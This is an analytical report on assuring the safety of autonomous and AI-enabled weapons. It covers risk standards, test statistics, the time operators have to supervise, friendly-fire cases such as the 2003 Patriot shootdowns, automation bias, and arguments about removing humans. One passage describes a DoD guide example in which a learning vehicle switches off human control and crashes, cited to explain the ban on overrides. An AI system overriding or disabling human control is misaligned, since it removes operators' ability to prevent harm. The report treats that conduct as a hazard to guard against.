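American weapons programmes assess these risks under *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the military standard for system safety. Its risk matrix combines the severity of a mishap with its likelihood. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. Likelihood ranges from frequent to improbable, and improbable generally means less than one in a million. A catastrophic hazard is a high risk if it is frequent, probable or occasional, a serious risk if it is remote, and a medium risk even if it is improbable. An army that launched 1,000 of the camera-only munitions, each with a 5% chance of hitting the wrong object, would expect 50 wrong strikes, which would be a high risk.

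The standard treats software differently, because the probability that a software function will fail "cannot be based on historical data". Analysts instead combine the severity of the mishap with the amount of control the software has. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how much analysis the programme must do. For an attack that could kill the wrong person, three versions of the munition might come out like this:

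| Version | Control category | Criticality index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with no chance of outside intervention | 1 | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Attacks unless an independent safeguard stops it in time | 2 | 1 | The same |
| Needs an operator to complete the command, with several independent safeguards | 3 | 2 | The same, except for the analysis of code |

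If a programme leaves out work required at index 1, it must record the software's contribution as a high risk. Its manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask the responsible official to accept the risk.

This system works less well for a neural network. Its code may consist mainly of instructions to multiply and add, and an analyst can confirm that these run correctly without learning which trucks the network will accept. A development team could finish every required task and still know little about the main danger. The U.S. Department of Defense's Precepts Guide expects present techniques to become insufficient as autonomous software grows more complex, and warns that a shortfall could prevent certification.

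Officials have known about the gap for some time. A 2023 presentation at a conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. An Army aviation briefing, DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), also noted a lack of detailed guidance. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard as a whole. The group could recommend revising the standard, replacing it with one from outside government, or combining the two approaches.

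A limited update in September 2023 added the protection of civilians to the standard, but the larger revision has taken longer. An Air Force (2026) supplement for one of its test complexes, dated 1 May, is still based on the 2023 version.

### Review boards and safety cases

Weapon safety boards check a programme's analysis. Hall explained in 2017 that any munition a US service could use in joint operations needed a joint weapon safety review, covering storage, handling, transport and use. The first safety assurance should be complete before full engineering development begins, when changing the design is still fairly cheap. The review was part of the Pentagon's process for approving military requirements. A new process replaced that one in January 2026, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, so the details of the review may have changed. Safety boards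 are separate from the senior policy review that some autonomous weapons need.

A board can ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use must be stated because "the munition is safe" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that the munition will strike the wrong object in fewer than one mission in 1,000 when searching 20 square kilometres of snowless farmland.

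The case then divides this claim into smaller ones. An analysis of the monitor might support the claim that the munition stays in its area, and records from exercises might support the claim that the crew enters the right coordinates. The claim about target recognition is harder to support. If the area contains 100 look-alikes and one real radar, the munition will pass about 50 look-alikes on average before finding the radar. To keep the chance of a wrong strike below 1 in 1,000, the software may wrongly accept no more than about 1 look-alike in 50,000.

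Setting out the argument in this way stops strong evidence for one claim from hiding weak evidence for another. But people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and may not look hard for flaws. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. A board therefore needs people who will try to disprove the argument, for instance by building a decoy that the software accepts as a target.

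### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the software passes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than the bound, at least 95% of such test series would include a failure.

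| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 240,000 |

The safety case above would need the 150,000 trials in the last row. Testers could in principle run that many if each trial meant showing the software one look-alike, especially with recorded pictures, but not if each meant flying a whole munition.

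The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers photograph 300 civilian vehicles 100 times each, giving 30,000 pictures, and the software rejects them all. If it tends to accept or reject a particular vehicle whatever the angle, the testers have run only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Software can also perform well on average but be dangerous in some conditions. Suppose its performance depends on 4 seasons, 5 kinds of terrain, 3 levels of light, 4 kinds of weather, 6 viewing angles, 5 types of camouflage and 4 distances. That makes 28,800 combinations, so 30,000 trials would cover each about once. One success in a given combination is very weak evidence, because it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% there. Demmick and Fornoff similarly estimate that the difficulty of testing grows exponentially with autonomy. Testers can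 reduce the problem by forbidding use in some conditions, which is another reason to have a narrow operational envelope.

Simulation makes trials cheaper, but a simulated truck is useful only if the software responds to it as it would to a real one. The Department of Defense requires testers to validate simulations that support decisions about buying weapons. Validation requires some real trials in the same conditions.

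### Enemies and updates

The calculation assumes that the weapon will meet the same mixture of objects in use as in testing, but an enemy will try to change that mixture. Suppose the software has passed 30,000 clean trials, but 5% of the objects it meets in combat are new decoys, and it accepts half of them as targets. Its failure rate is then about 2.5%, 250 times the upper bound from the tests, even though the test results were correct for the objects tested. Hall warned that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how a system will perform against an adaptive adversary.

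Success can also make the old figures misleading. If the munitions destroy the radars they recognise most easily, the remaining ones will tend to be better camouflaged. With fewer recognisable radars left, a larger share of strikes will hit the wrong object even if the false-match rate stays the same.

Engineers can update the software to handle new decoys, but each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Suppose a team runs 1,000 trials a day and updates the recognition software every two weeks. Each version gets at most 14,000 trials, so even with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate never falls below about 2 in 10,000.

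The team could replay old recordings through each new version overnight to check whether an update had broken something that used to work. But if engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same recordings, the recordings stop being an independent test. The team also needs recordings that the engineers have never seen, and has to replace them regularly.

Run-time assurance helps less with updates to target-recognition software than with updates to other software. Nagarajan and colleagues list faster updates as a benefit, because engineers can change the complex function with little change to the original certification. This makes sense for navigation, where the monitor enforces the same boundary however the new software steers. But after an update that made it more likely to accept storm radars as targets, a munition could still pass every check of area and time.

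### Testing military AI since 2025

American guidance on testing has grown. Defense Acquisition University lists a February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development. An instruction from December 2024 covers operational testing, in which forces try a system under realistic conditions.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number, arguing that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The military services run most trials themselves, so the order did not directly reduce the number of trials, but it left fewer independent officials to ask whether the trials included a competent enemy.

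The Pentagon has also begun to regulate software that AI helps to write. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records would help a safety board determine which earlier tests still apply after an update. The human review could become a bottleneck if AI produces changes faster than people can understand them.

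Measured results are much harder to find than guidance. Simpson's 25% is one of the few public figures for military target recognition, but it comes from an experimental program in 2021, so it is weak evidence of how accurate today's software is. Without published error rates for particular weapons and conditions, outsiders cannot tell whether a fielded munition would mistake closer to one in 100 look-alikes for a target or one in 50,000.

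The September instruction also requires Pentagon organisations to keep monitoring AI's performance while it is in use. Analysts can do this for software that sorts satellite pictures by checking a sample the next day. But a loitering munition that attacks without a communications link sends back no picture, and its computer is destroyed on impact. Someone has to fly another drone over the wreckage to find out whether it hit a radar or a crane.

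## What a human supervisor can do in the time available

Monitoring software can check a munition's position and the time, but it can't detect when the munition has mistaken a truck for an enemy radar. Armies often rely on a person to catch that kind of mistake. This works only if the person can see the mistake while there is still time to stop the attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

In-the-loop and on-the-loop supervision differ mainly in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator of the imaginary radar-hunting munition falls asleep, an in-the-loop version keeps circling until its fuel runs low, because it needs approval for each target. An on-the-loop version attacks unless somebody stops it, so it dives at the first truck that matches its target profile. An out-of-the-loop version would do the same even if the operator were awake, because the operator could not stop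 it.

The labels reveal little about a person's real influence without the answers to four questions:

- What does the person see?
- How long does the person have?
- What may the person decide?
- Does the command still reach the weapon?

Suppose two operators are in the loop. One watches live video of a truck for three minutes, can ask an analyst about it and is free to refuse. The other sees a red square marked "radar, 94%", has five seconds to respond, and has orders to approve anything above 90%. The second operator adds almost nothing to the software's decision. Someone on the loop, with clear video and a minute to act, could prevent more mistakes than the second operator.

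A weak answer to any of the four questions can make the other three irrelevant. If each answer were adequate 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be adequate only about 66% of the time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives similar conditions in a general theory of control, in which control requires sensing, deciding and intervening, and can fail for lack of "reaction time" or "reach". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), which is about AI agents and not weapons, warns against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

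### What the Precepts Guide asks for

In the U.S. Department of Defense's Precepts Guide, OSP-1 calls for giving the operator adequate mission information, including the rules for using force, the latest intelligence, the weather, the distance to other friendly machines, the state of the sensors and weapons, and any known anomalies. The anomalies are easy to overlook, but an operator who knows that the camera tends to confuse cranes with radars in low sun can look more carefully at dusk. OSP-6 is meant to keep the operator aware of autonomous behaviour, and for this the guide suggests labels on the controller, simple diagrams, training, and separate controls for searching and firing.

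The guide gives no minimum time for a decision. In one of its examples, a civilian wanders into a convoy of robotic vehicles, and the operator needs enough time to regain control. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle travels 50 metres while an operator spends five seconds working out what has happened.

Under OSP-8, a human should preferably consent to each shot, but authorised software may consent instead by applying criteria that the operator set or verified beforehand. DSP-14 is stricter about attacks on people. Software may recommend a human target, but the operator must make the final decision unless the weapon has passed a senior review.

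Two precepts deal with taking control back. OSP-9 says that the operator should be able to do so "as appropriate and feasible", and the guide accepts that this will sometimes be impossible. PSP-5 says that a machine must never override human control or refuse a request to return it. The two are compatible because a munition violates PSP-5 if it ignores a command it has received, but not if jamming prevents the command from reaching it. In the guide's example, a vehicle that is learning to get round obstacles switches off human control and has a collision that its operator could have prevented.

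The guide partly justifies this ban by assuming that the operator has better information than the machine. That is often true, but an operator with delayed video might steer a vehicle into a ditch that its own sensors had detected. The guide's better argument is that nobody knows whether designers can keep a fully autonomous machine's goals from diverging from those of its users. If they can't, somebody needs the authority to overrule the machine, even if that person is sometimes wrong.

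Handovers can also cause mistakes. A crew may need to pass a munition to another control station if it is flying out of range, the first station is under fire or the operator there has too much to do. Under OSP-12, the outgoing operator keeps control until the incoming one confirms that all the necessary data has arrived, and only then tells them to take over. Without such a procedure, each operator might think the other was watching the munition. If the exchange took 20 seconds, it would take up a third of the munition's final dive, so a crew would do better to finish it before the dive or wait until afterwards.

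### A budget of 33 seconds

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 10 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 33 seconds, but the operator gets only part of that time. The ship's interceptor averages 500 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres away, so that the debris falls short of the ship.

| Step | Time used | Time left |
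|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the missile | – | 33.3 s |
| Software confirms the track and classifies it | 5 s | 28.3 s |
| Display shows an alert and the operator notices it | 3 s | 25.3 s |
| Interceptor leaves its launcher | 1 s | 24.3 s |
| Interceptor flies 2 km | 4 s | 20.3 s |
| Time the missile would need for its last 2 km | 6.7 s | 13.7 s |

The operator therefore has about 14 seconds for judgement. In general, if $D$ is the detection range, $d$ the closest acceptable distance for the hit, $v$ the missile's speed and $u$ the interceptor's, the time for judgement is

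$$t = \frac{D-d}{v} - \frac{d}{u} - t_{\text{track}} - t_{\text{display}} - t_{\text{launch}}$$

In 14 seconds, an operator can look at the object's speed and height, send it another electronic query and glance at a list of friendly flights. That might be enough time to recognise a helicopter, but not to discuss an ambiguous track with another ship. Hesitating for too long may lead to the loss of the ship if the operator must approve each shot (in the loop), or of a friendly aircraft if the weapon fires unless the operator stops it (on the loop).

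The crew has much less time for judgement if it wants to leave room for a second shot. If the first interceptor misses, the crew needs perhaps 3 seconds to see that it has missed and another 5 to launch a second one and reach the missile 2 kilometres out. The first interception therefore has to happen 4.4 kilometres away, and because the interceptor needs longer to get there, less than one second remains for judgement. Against a missile three times as fast, there is no time for judgement even with a single shot, because the crew would have to fire about 4 seconds before the operator noticed the alert.

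Earlier detection would help much more than faster operators would. If another ship or an aircraft detected the original missile at 20 kilometres, the operator would have 33 more seconds for judgement, or about 47 in total. Without earlier detection, people have to make most of their decisions before the missile appears, for instance by switching the defence to automatic only when they expect an attack and no friendly aircraft are due.

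### One person and several weapons

Roboticists use a simple formula to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. The span of control is

$$N = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Suppose each munition flies an average of 6 minutes before it finds a possible target, and the operator needs 40 seconds to study the picture, check the map and decide. The formula gives 360/40 + 1, or 10 munitions. While one munition flies unattended for 6 minutes, the operator has just enough time to deal with the other nine.

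This assumes that the munitions are identical and that their alerts arrive at even intervals. It also assumes that the operator never tires and loses no time switching between pictures, and that delay in attending to a munition does no harm. An average over a quiet hour is a poor guide to conditions in the worst minute.

Waiting matters most when the munition is already diving. With a working link, the operator then has at most 55 seconds to stop the attack, so a 40-second decision must start within 15 seconds of the alert. An alert that arrives in the first 25 seconds of another decision will wait longer than that. If alerts come at random, the chance of at least one such alert during any given decision is about 46% with 10 munitions per operator, 13% with 3 and 7% with 2. To keep this chance below 10%, an army could give each operator at most two munitions.

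Real alerts may also come in clusters. If an enemy switches on five radars to meet an air raid, five munitions may alert the operator at once. With on-the-loop munitions, the operator can finish only one decision before it is too late to stop the other four attacks, which would go ahead without an effective check. In-the-loop munitions would circle until the operator was ready, using some fuel and perhaps letting some radars escape. The formula is a better guide for weapons that can safely wait.

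Military conditions tend to lengthen interaction time. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) expect each soldier to direct more robots, and list limited bandwidth, delays and unstable signals among the difficulties. They want people to move from controlling robots to commanding them, setting the purpose and limits and leaving more of the details to the machine. That lengthens neglect time, so under the formula one person can supervise more weapons, but that person examines fewer of the individual attacks.

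When one operator controls several machines, the U.S. Department of Defense recommends that designers rank the operator's tasks and limit how many there are. The display should give access to the latest safety information for every machine, and the system should detect and report when the operator's performance is declining. Detecting a decline would help when the operator is tired, but it couldn't give even a rested operator enough time to make five decisions.

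### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was flying at the published speed and height and had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no answer. The track met all the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence.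 The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The crew had about one minute to decide, four times as long as the operator in the ship example. They also had the authority to hold fire, and nothing suggests that their controls failed. But nearly all the information in front of them was wrong or missing:

- The computer's criteria were very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known Iraqi threat. A descending Tornado fitted them.
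- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all the coalition's aircraft used.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

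The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little on recognising false alarms. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The American and British findings differed in emphasis. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules but listed the rules as a contributory factor. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

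On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC story reformatted by NBC News Clone, quotes the official summary. Two Patriot batteries each reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre. The centre ordered the battery that appeared to be under attack to "launch status", and two interceptors launched. Soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status, but the summary did not explain how. According to White's father, the pilot radioed that he had seen the launches and tried to evade the missiles, but they reached him in less than 10 seconds.

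The quoted passage includes no order to fire between the order to prepare the battery and the launch of two missiles. If the battery was in an automatic mode, the order to prepare may have been the last human decision, whether or not the people in the command centre realised it. The two batteries may also have agreed because of a common-cause failure, in which the same feature of the aircraft's flight path misled the same software twice. The summary gave no reason for either battery's mistake.

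The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both cases. It judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles because its batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and at least eight engagements succeeded. But the board also found that the system's operation was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles.

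At that ratio, even very accurate software would produce a large share of false alarms. If it mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about 4 false alarms over the 41,000 flights, alongside 9 real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. There were more opportunities for error than flights, because several batteries could see the same flight. The board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

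The official documents from the time contain more recommendations than completed changes. In May 2004, the Ministry of Defence reported that it was carrying out its inquiry's recommendations, including an identification check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of identification failure. The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, which would need new software, displays and training. It also recommended that the Pentagon repair the encrypted identification system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and set up safe return corridors for aircraft.

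More operator control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado. The operators who shot it down already had a minute and could have waited. They needed a reason to doubt the symbol on the screen, or a doctrine requiring them to use more of that minute.

### Two decades later, in the Red Sea

Human supervision can also fail after people learn that something is wrong. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and shot it down. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), both crew members ejected safely, and a missile missed a second jet by about 100 feet.

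Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. A legal officer with the carrier group noticed friendly "blue tracks" on what the Navy had taken for an anti-ship missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of possible friendly fire spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or hold fire for almost five minutes. The Navy relieved the cruiser's commanding officer the following month.

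The time budget above assumes that an operator who notices a mistake acts at once. In this case, someone still had to give an order after the warning, and nobody did for about twenty times as long as the 14 seconds. Crews therefore need to know in advance who may order a ceasefire and how little evidence justifies one.

### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong suggestion. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is right.

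In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from a few visible features. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant made ten identifications, with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether its source had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing, and whether it was correct.

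People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the suggestion came from the AI, the researchers' model gave a 20% probability of a change for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident and that more knowledge corrects this.

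The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer does not necessarily show bias. Participants got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so deferring to a well-tested adviser may have been sensible. There were also few people at the top of the knowledge scale, as only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. According to the paper's text, the cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and the comparison group 11.6%, but the summary tables give 14% and 23%. On either set of figures, the cadets switched about 60% as often as the comparison group.

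The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how much testing the adviser had been through. They switched 8.5% of the time when told the testing was extensive and 4.6% when told it was incomplete, while the public's rates barely changed. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets. Their response to testing is encouraging, because a supervisor ought to trust a well-tested system more than an untested one.

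To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at the easier rounds in which an AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of these rounds. The researchers left out the harder rounds because one identifying feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice themselves. But real supervisors are often in that position. The Patriot crew could not see the Tornado, so even an unbiased person might have fired.

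It isn't clear how much of the cadets' advantage came from their education. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, and people who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The public also took the test three years earlier, and most of the countries in the public survey had no cadets in the comparison. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't definitively show that training made the difference. A stronger study would randomly assign some cadets to extra training and then test all the cadets under pressure in a realistic exercise.

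Algorithm aversion can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues write that when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Operators therefore need to learn when a particular machine is likely to be wrong, not simply to distrust machines.

### Training, displays and more time

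Many of these failures have practical remedies, so supervision can be more than a formality. Better training could teach crews which errors to expect, better displays could make those errors visible, and a slower tempo could give crews time to act on them.

The Tornado inquiry provides unusually direct support for a slower tempo, since a short delay would probably have given the computer enough time to correct itself. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and a crew cannot know in advance whether it is. But an army can decide beforehand how long its crews should wait, based on the kinds of weapons the enemy has and the number of friendly flights expected that night.

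The evidence on training is more mixed. The Ministry of Defence identified a lack of practice at recognising false alarms, which instructors could remedy. The cadet study is consistent with a benefit from education but doesn't prove one. Reliable machines can also make people less careful. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct alerts has had little practice at catching a wrong one. Exercises with deliberate false alarms might help, as long as operators can't easily tell an exercise from the real thing.

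Kahn and colleagues cite research favouring displays that make users check the machine's output independently. Adding an explanation can increase misplaced trust if it is too simple or too demanding to follow. For the imaginary munition, a display with the text "radar: antenna and truck detected" might only make the operator more confident. One that showed the raw picture beside a photograph of a storm radar would encourage the operator to look for differences, but designers have to budget time for that comparison.

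These remedies suit loitering munitions better than missile defences. A munition with a working link can circle for two minutes while its operator studies a truck, but a ship's crew must respond before an incoming missile arrives. Slower decisions also require more operators. In the earlier example, increasing interaction time from 40 seconds to 2 minutes reduces the number of munitions one operator can supervise from 10 to 4, before allowing for alerts that arrive together.

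Armies are under pressure to use the time that software saves for something other than checking targets. Kahn and colleagues report that US forces in the war with Iran used Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data and helps identify targets, to give commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Commanders could use the saved time to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets. A reviewer on an eight-hour shift has 48 minutes for each proposed attack if there are 10 to check, but only one minute if the software produces 480, the same time that the Patriot crew had for the Tornado.

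## Whether removing people makes weapons safer

A supervisor who has one minute per target and tends to trust the screen may seem to add little, and the weapon might even be safer without one. But arguments for removing people often confuse taking the crew out of the vehicle with taking the operator out of the choice of target. It also matters whose safety improves, because a change that protects a pilot may do nothing for people on the ground.

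### Keeping crews out of danger

After an F-15E fighter was shot down over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue its two-person crew, according to CSIS. If the aircraft had been unmanned, there would have been no crew to rescue and no need for rescuers to risk their lives. CSIS concludes that it makes economic and moral sense to send robots to the front and pull people back.

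This argument assumes that a machine without a crew can do the same job and that running it does not put other people in similar danger. But people still work around unmanned machines. In September 2023, the spinning propeller of a Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, killed Stephanie Rodriguez-Cosme, a 32-year-old test engineer, during ground testing. Air Force Times (2024) reports that investigators blamed incorrect training, inattention, poor communication and a rush to make up for earlier delays. Pilots of small drones also have to stay within radio range, where the enemy can hunt for them.

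Remote control can protect aircrew without autonomy, since a Reaper's pilot flies the aircraft from a remote station. Autonomy adds protection only where remote control fails or puts pilots at risk. For instance, the enemy may jam the link, so that the army would otherwise have to send a crewed aircraft, or may find pilots by their transmissions.

Hall wrote that the United States and like-minded countries might be more willing to enter a conflict or use lethal force if they expected to lose fewer of their own people. That could increase harm to civilians, which depends on the number of attacks as well as the harm from each one. If an unmanned aircraft halves the civilian deaths per attack but its owner attacks three times as often, total civilian deaths rise by half.

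Hall offered this as a possibility, not a measured effect. Some of the extra attacks might be justified, such as those that stop an army from shelling a city. Russia's air campaign shows how large the volume of attacks can become. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. But missiles have no crew either, so that ratio probably has more to do with the low price of drones than with the safety of pilots.

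### A machine that can afford to wait

Soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong person because they fear that waiting will get them killed. In his essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (c. 2013), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a robot need not put its own survival first. When a target is uncertain, it could follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy, even if it would be destroyed as a result.

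If a car approaches a checkpoint at 15 metres per second without slowing down, and soldiers notice it 150 metres away, they have 6 seconds to decide whether to fire before it is within 60 metres, where a bomb inside could kill them. A robot standing there alone could let the car come all the way, which would give the robot 4 more seconds. If the driver was only distracted, nobody would get hurt. If one such car in 500 carries a bomb, an army whose robots always waited would lose one robot for every 499 harmless cars spared.

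However, somebody has to program the robot to wait, and a commander has to order it to wait and be willing to lose it. A commander with three robots left and no replacements coming may not give that order. Attackers who learned the rule could also drive bombs at the robots until replacing them became too expensive. And many weapons protect something besides themselves. A robot with a platoon asleep just behind it has about as little time as the soldiers did, and a ship's missile defence can't wait either.

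Remote operators are also out of danger, so their record partly tests the argument. Arkin mentions well-documented abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones and treats them as evidence of human failings. The abuses also suggest that people who are in no danger can still kill the wrong person. Fear does explain some mistakes, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought it was defending itself. But a remotely operated weapon gives its operator the same freedom to wait before firing, provided the communications link works.

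### Tiredness, anger and revenge

Arkin lists conditions that may explain why war crimes persist, including heavy losses that make soldiers want revenge, weak leadership, poor training, unclear orders and dehumanising names for the enemy. A machine does not get tired or angry, so it would not shoot prisoners in revenge. It might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, as Arkin says the crew of the Vincennes did.

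Even if a weapon has no emotions, the people who decide where to send it still do. A commander who wants revenge on a town can load a target profile that matches any van and draw the search area around the town centre. Some soldiers would refuse such an order, but the munition would carry it out. Arkin acknowledges that armies may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse. Unclear orders would be just as much of a problem for a machine as for a soldier, because a machine cannot ask what its commander meant unless someone has designed it to do so.

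Machines also make mistakes that people seldom make. Hall points out that they lack the common sense a person would use to check faulty data, so they can be deceived in ways that people can't. A fair comparison therefore counts all the errors each makes. A robot that never took revenge but mistook one tractor in 200 for an armoured vehicle might kill more civilians than the soldiers it replaced.

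Arkin expected robots to become better than soldiers at obeying the law of war, but "not soon and not easily", and at first only in narrow, well-defined situations. The prototype at Georgia Tech had run only in simulation. Arkin supported a moratorium on such weapons until they met international standards. Software now recognises objects far better than it did then, but recognising objects is only one part of obeying the law of war.

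Arkin also suggests that robots deployed alongside soldiers could record any crimes they detected, and that their presence might deter some. An unarmed camera could also record crimes and perhaps deter them.

### Better sensors

Arkin expects robots to carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that works through walls, and to combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. A weapon that detects civilians could spare those who would otherwise die because attackers did not know they were there.

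The same sensors could usually feed an operator's screen, so this is mainly an argument for better sensors. It supports autonomy only when the link to the operator is down or there is too little time for a person to look. More detail also doesn't necessarily identify people. A radar might show four people behind a wall without showing whether they are soldiers or the family that owns the house.

Arkin compares autonomous weapons with precision-guided munitions, which Human Rights Watch has said armies have a moral duty to use in cities. Guidance makes a bomb land closer to the point a person chose. If bombs land 5 metres from that point on average instead of 50, the area at risk from a miss shrinks about a hundredfold. But an autonomous weapon also chooses where to aim, and accuracy does not protect the driver of a civilian lorry if the software selects that lorry as a target. Commanders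 may also cancel out some of the benefit by approving attacks near civilians that they would have ruled out with a less accurate weapon.

### Defences that react in seconds

Speed is the best argument for taking the operator out of the decision. The United States has long used weapons that fire automatically to protect ships from missiles, and bases from rockets, artillery and mortar shells. When a crew has less than a second to decide, a weapon that needs its approval may fire too late to save the people it is supposed to protect.

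The case for removing people assumes that nearly everything that matches the target profile is a threat. This is a sound assumption for mortar shells, since nothing civilian flies like one. It is weaker for missiles, which can look like a descending jet on radar, and weaker still where friendly aircraft are common. The speed that makes such a weapon useful also leaves less time to correct a mistake, because a gun that can destroy a missile in four seconds can destroy a helicopter just as quickly.

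### One mistake across a whole fleet

A weapon could make fewer mistakes than people do and still be more dangerous. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016), Paul Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one that people control, but he is mainly concerned with how much damage it could do before somebody stepped in.

A weapon's damage potential, as Scharre calls it, depends on how much harm one engagement can do, how fast the weapon engages, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can go and how long people take to correct a failure. HARM, an American missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for radars for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. If both had the same faulty seeker, Harpy would have many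 more chances to find a wrong target, although each weapon can hit only one.

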